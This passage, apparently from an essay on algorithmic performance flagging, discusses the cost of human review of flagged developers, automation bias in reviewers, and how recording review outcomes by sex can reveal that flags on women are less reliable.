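Before acting on a flag, an employer can have someone examine the developer's work. The reviewer can catch errors that arise because the model's features don't record some work, such as a month spent on a design that two teams are now building. But at three hours per case, checking the 600 people whom the model flags in the invented company would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person.

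Evidence on whether people correct algorithms' biases is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following a hiring algorithm led to better or less conventional hires, but also one in which people guided by algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone. Reviewers should therefore reach a judgement before they see the score. Including some developers the model didn't flag would stop reviewers from assuming that everyone on their list is a problem.

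Good reviews also provide evidence about the model. In the version of the example where managers had wrongly given 200 women low ratings, the model flagged 200 men and 400 women. Careful reviewers would clear 80 of the men (40%) and 280 of the women (70%). An employer who recorded those decisions by sex would see, without a separate audit, that flags on women were much less reliable. But unless the employer retrains the model on the reviewers' verdicts or fixes the features, it will probably flag many of the same women next quarter.
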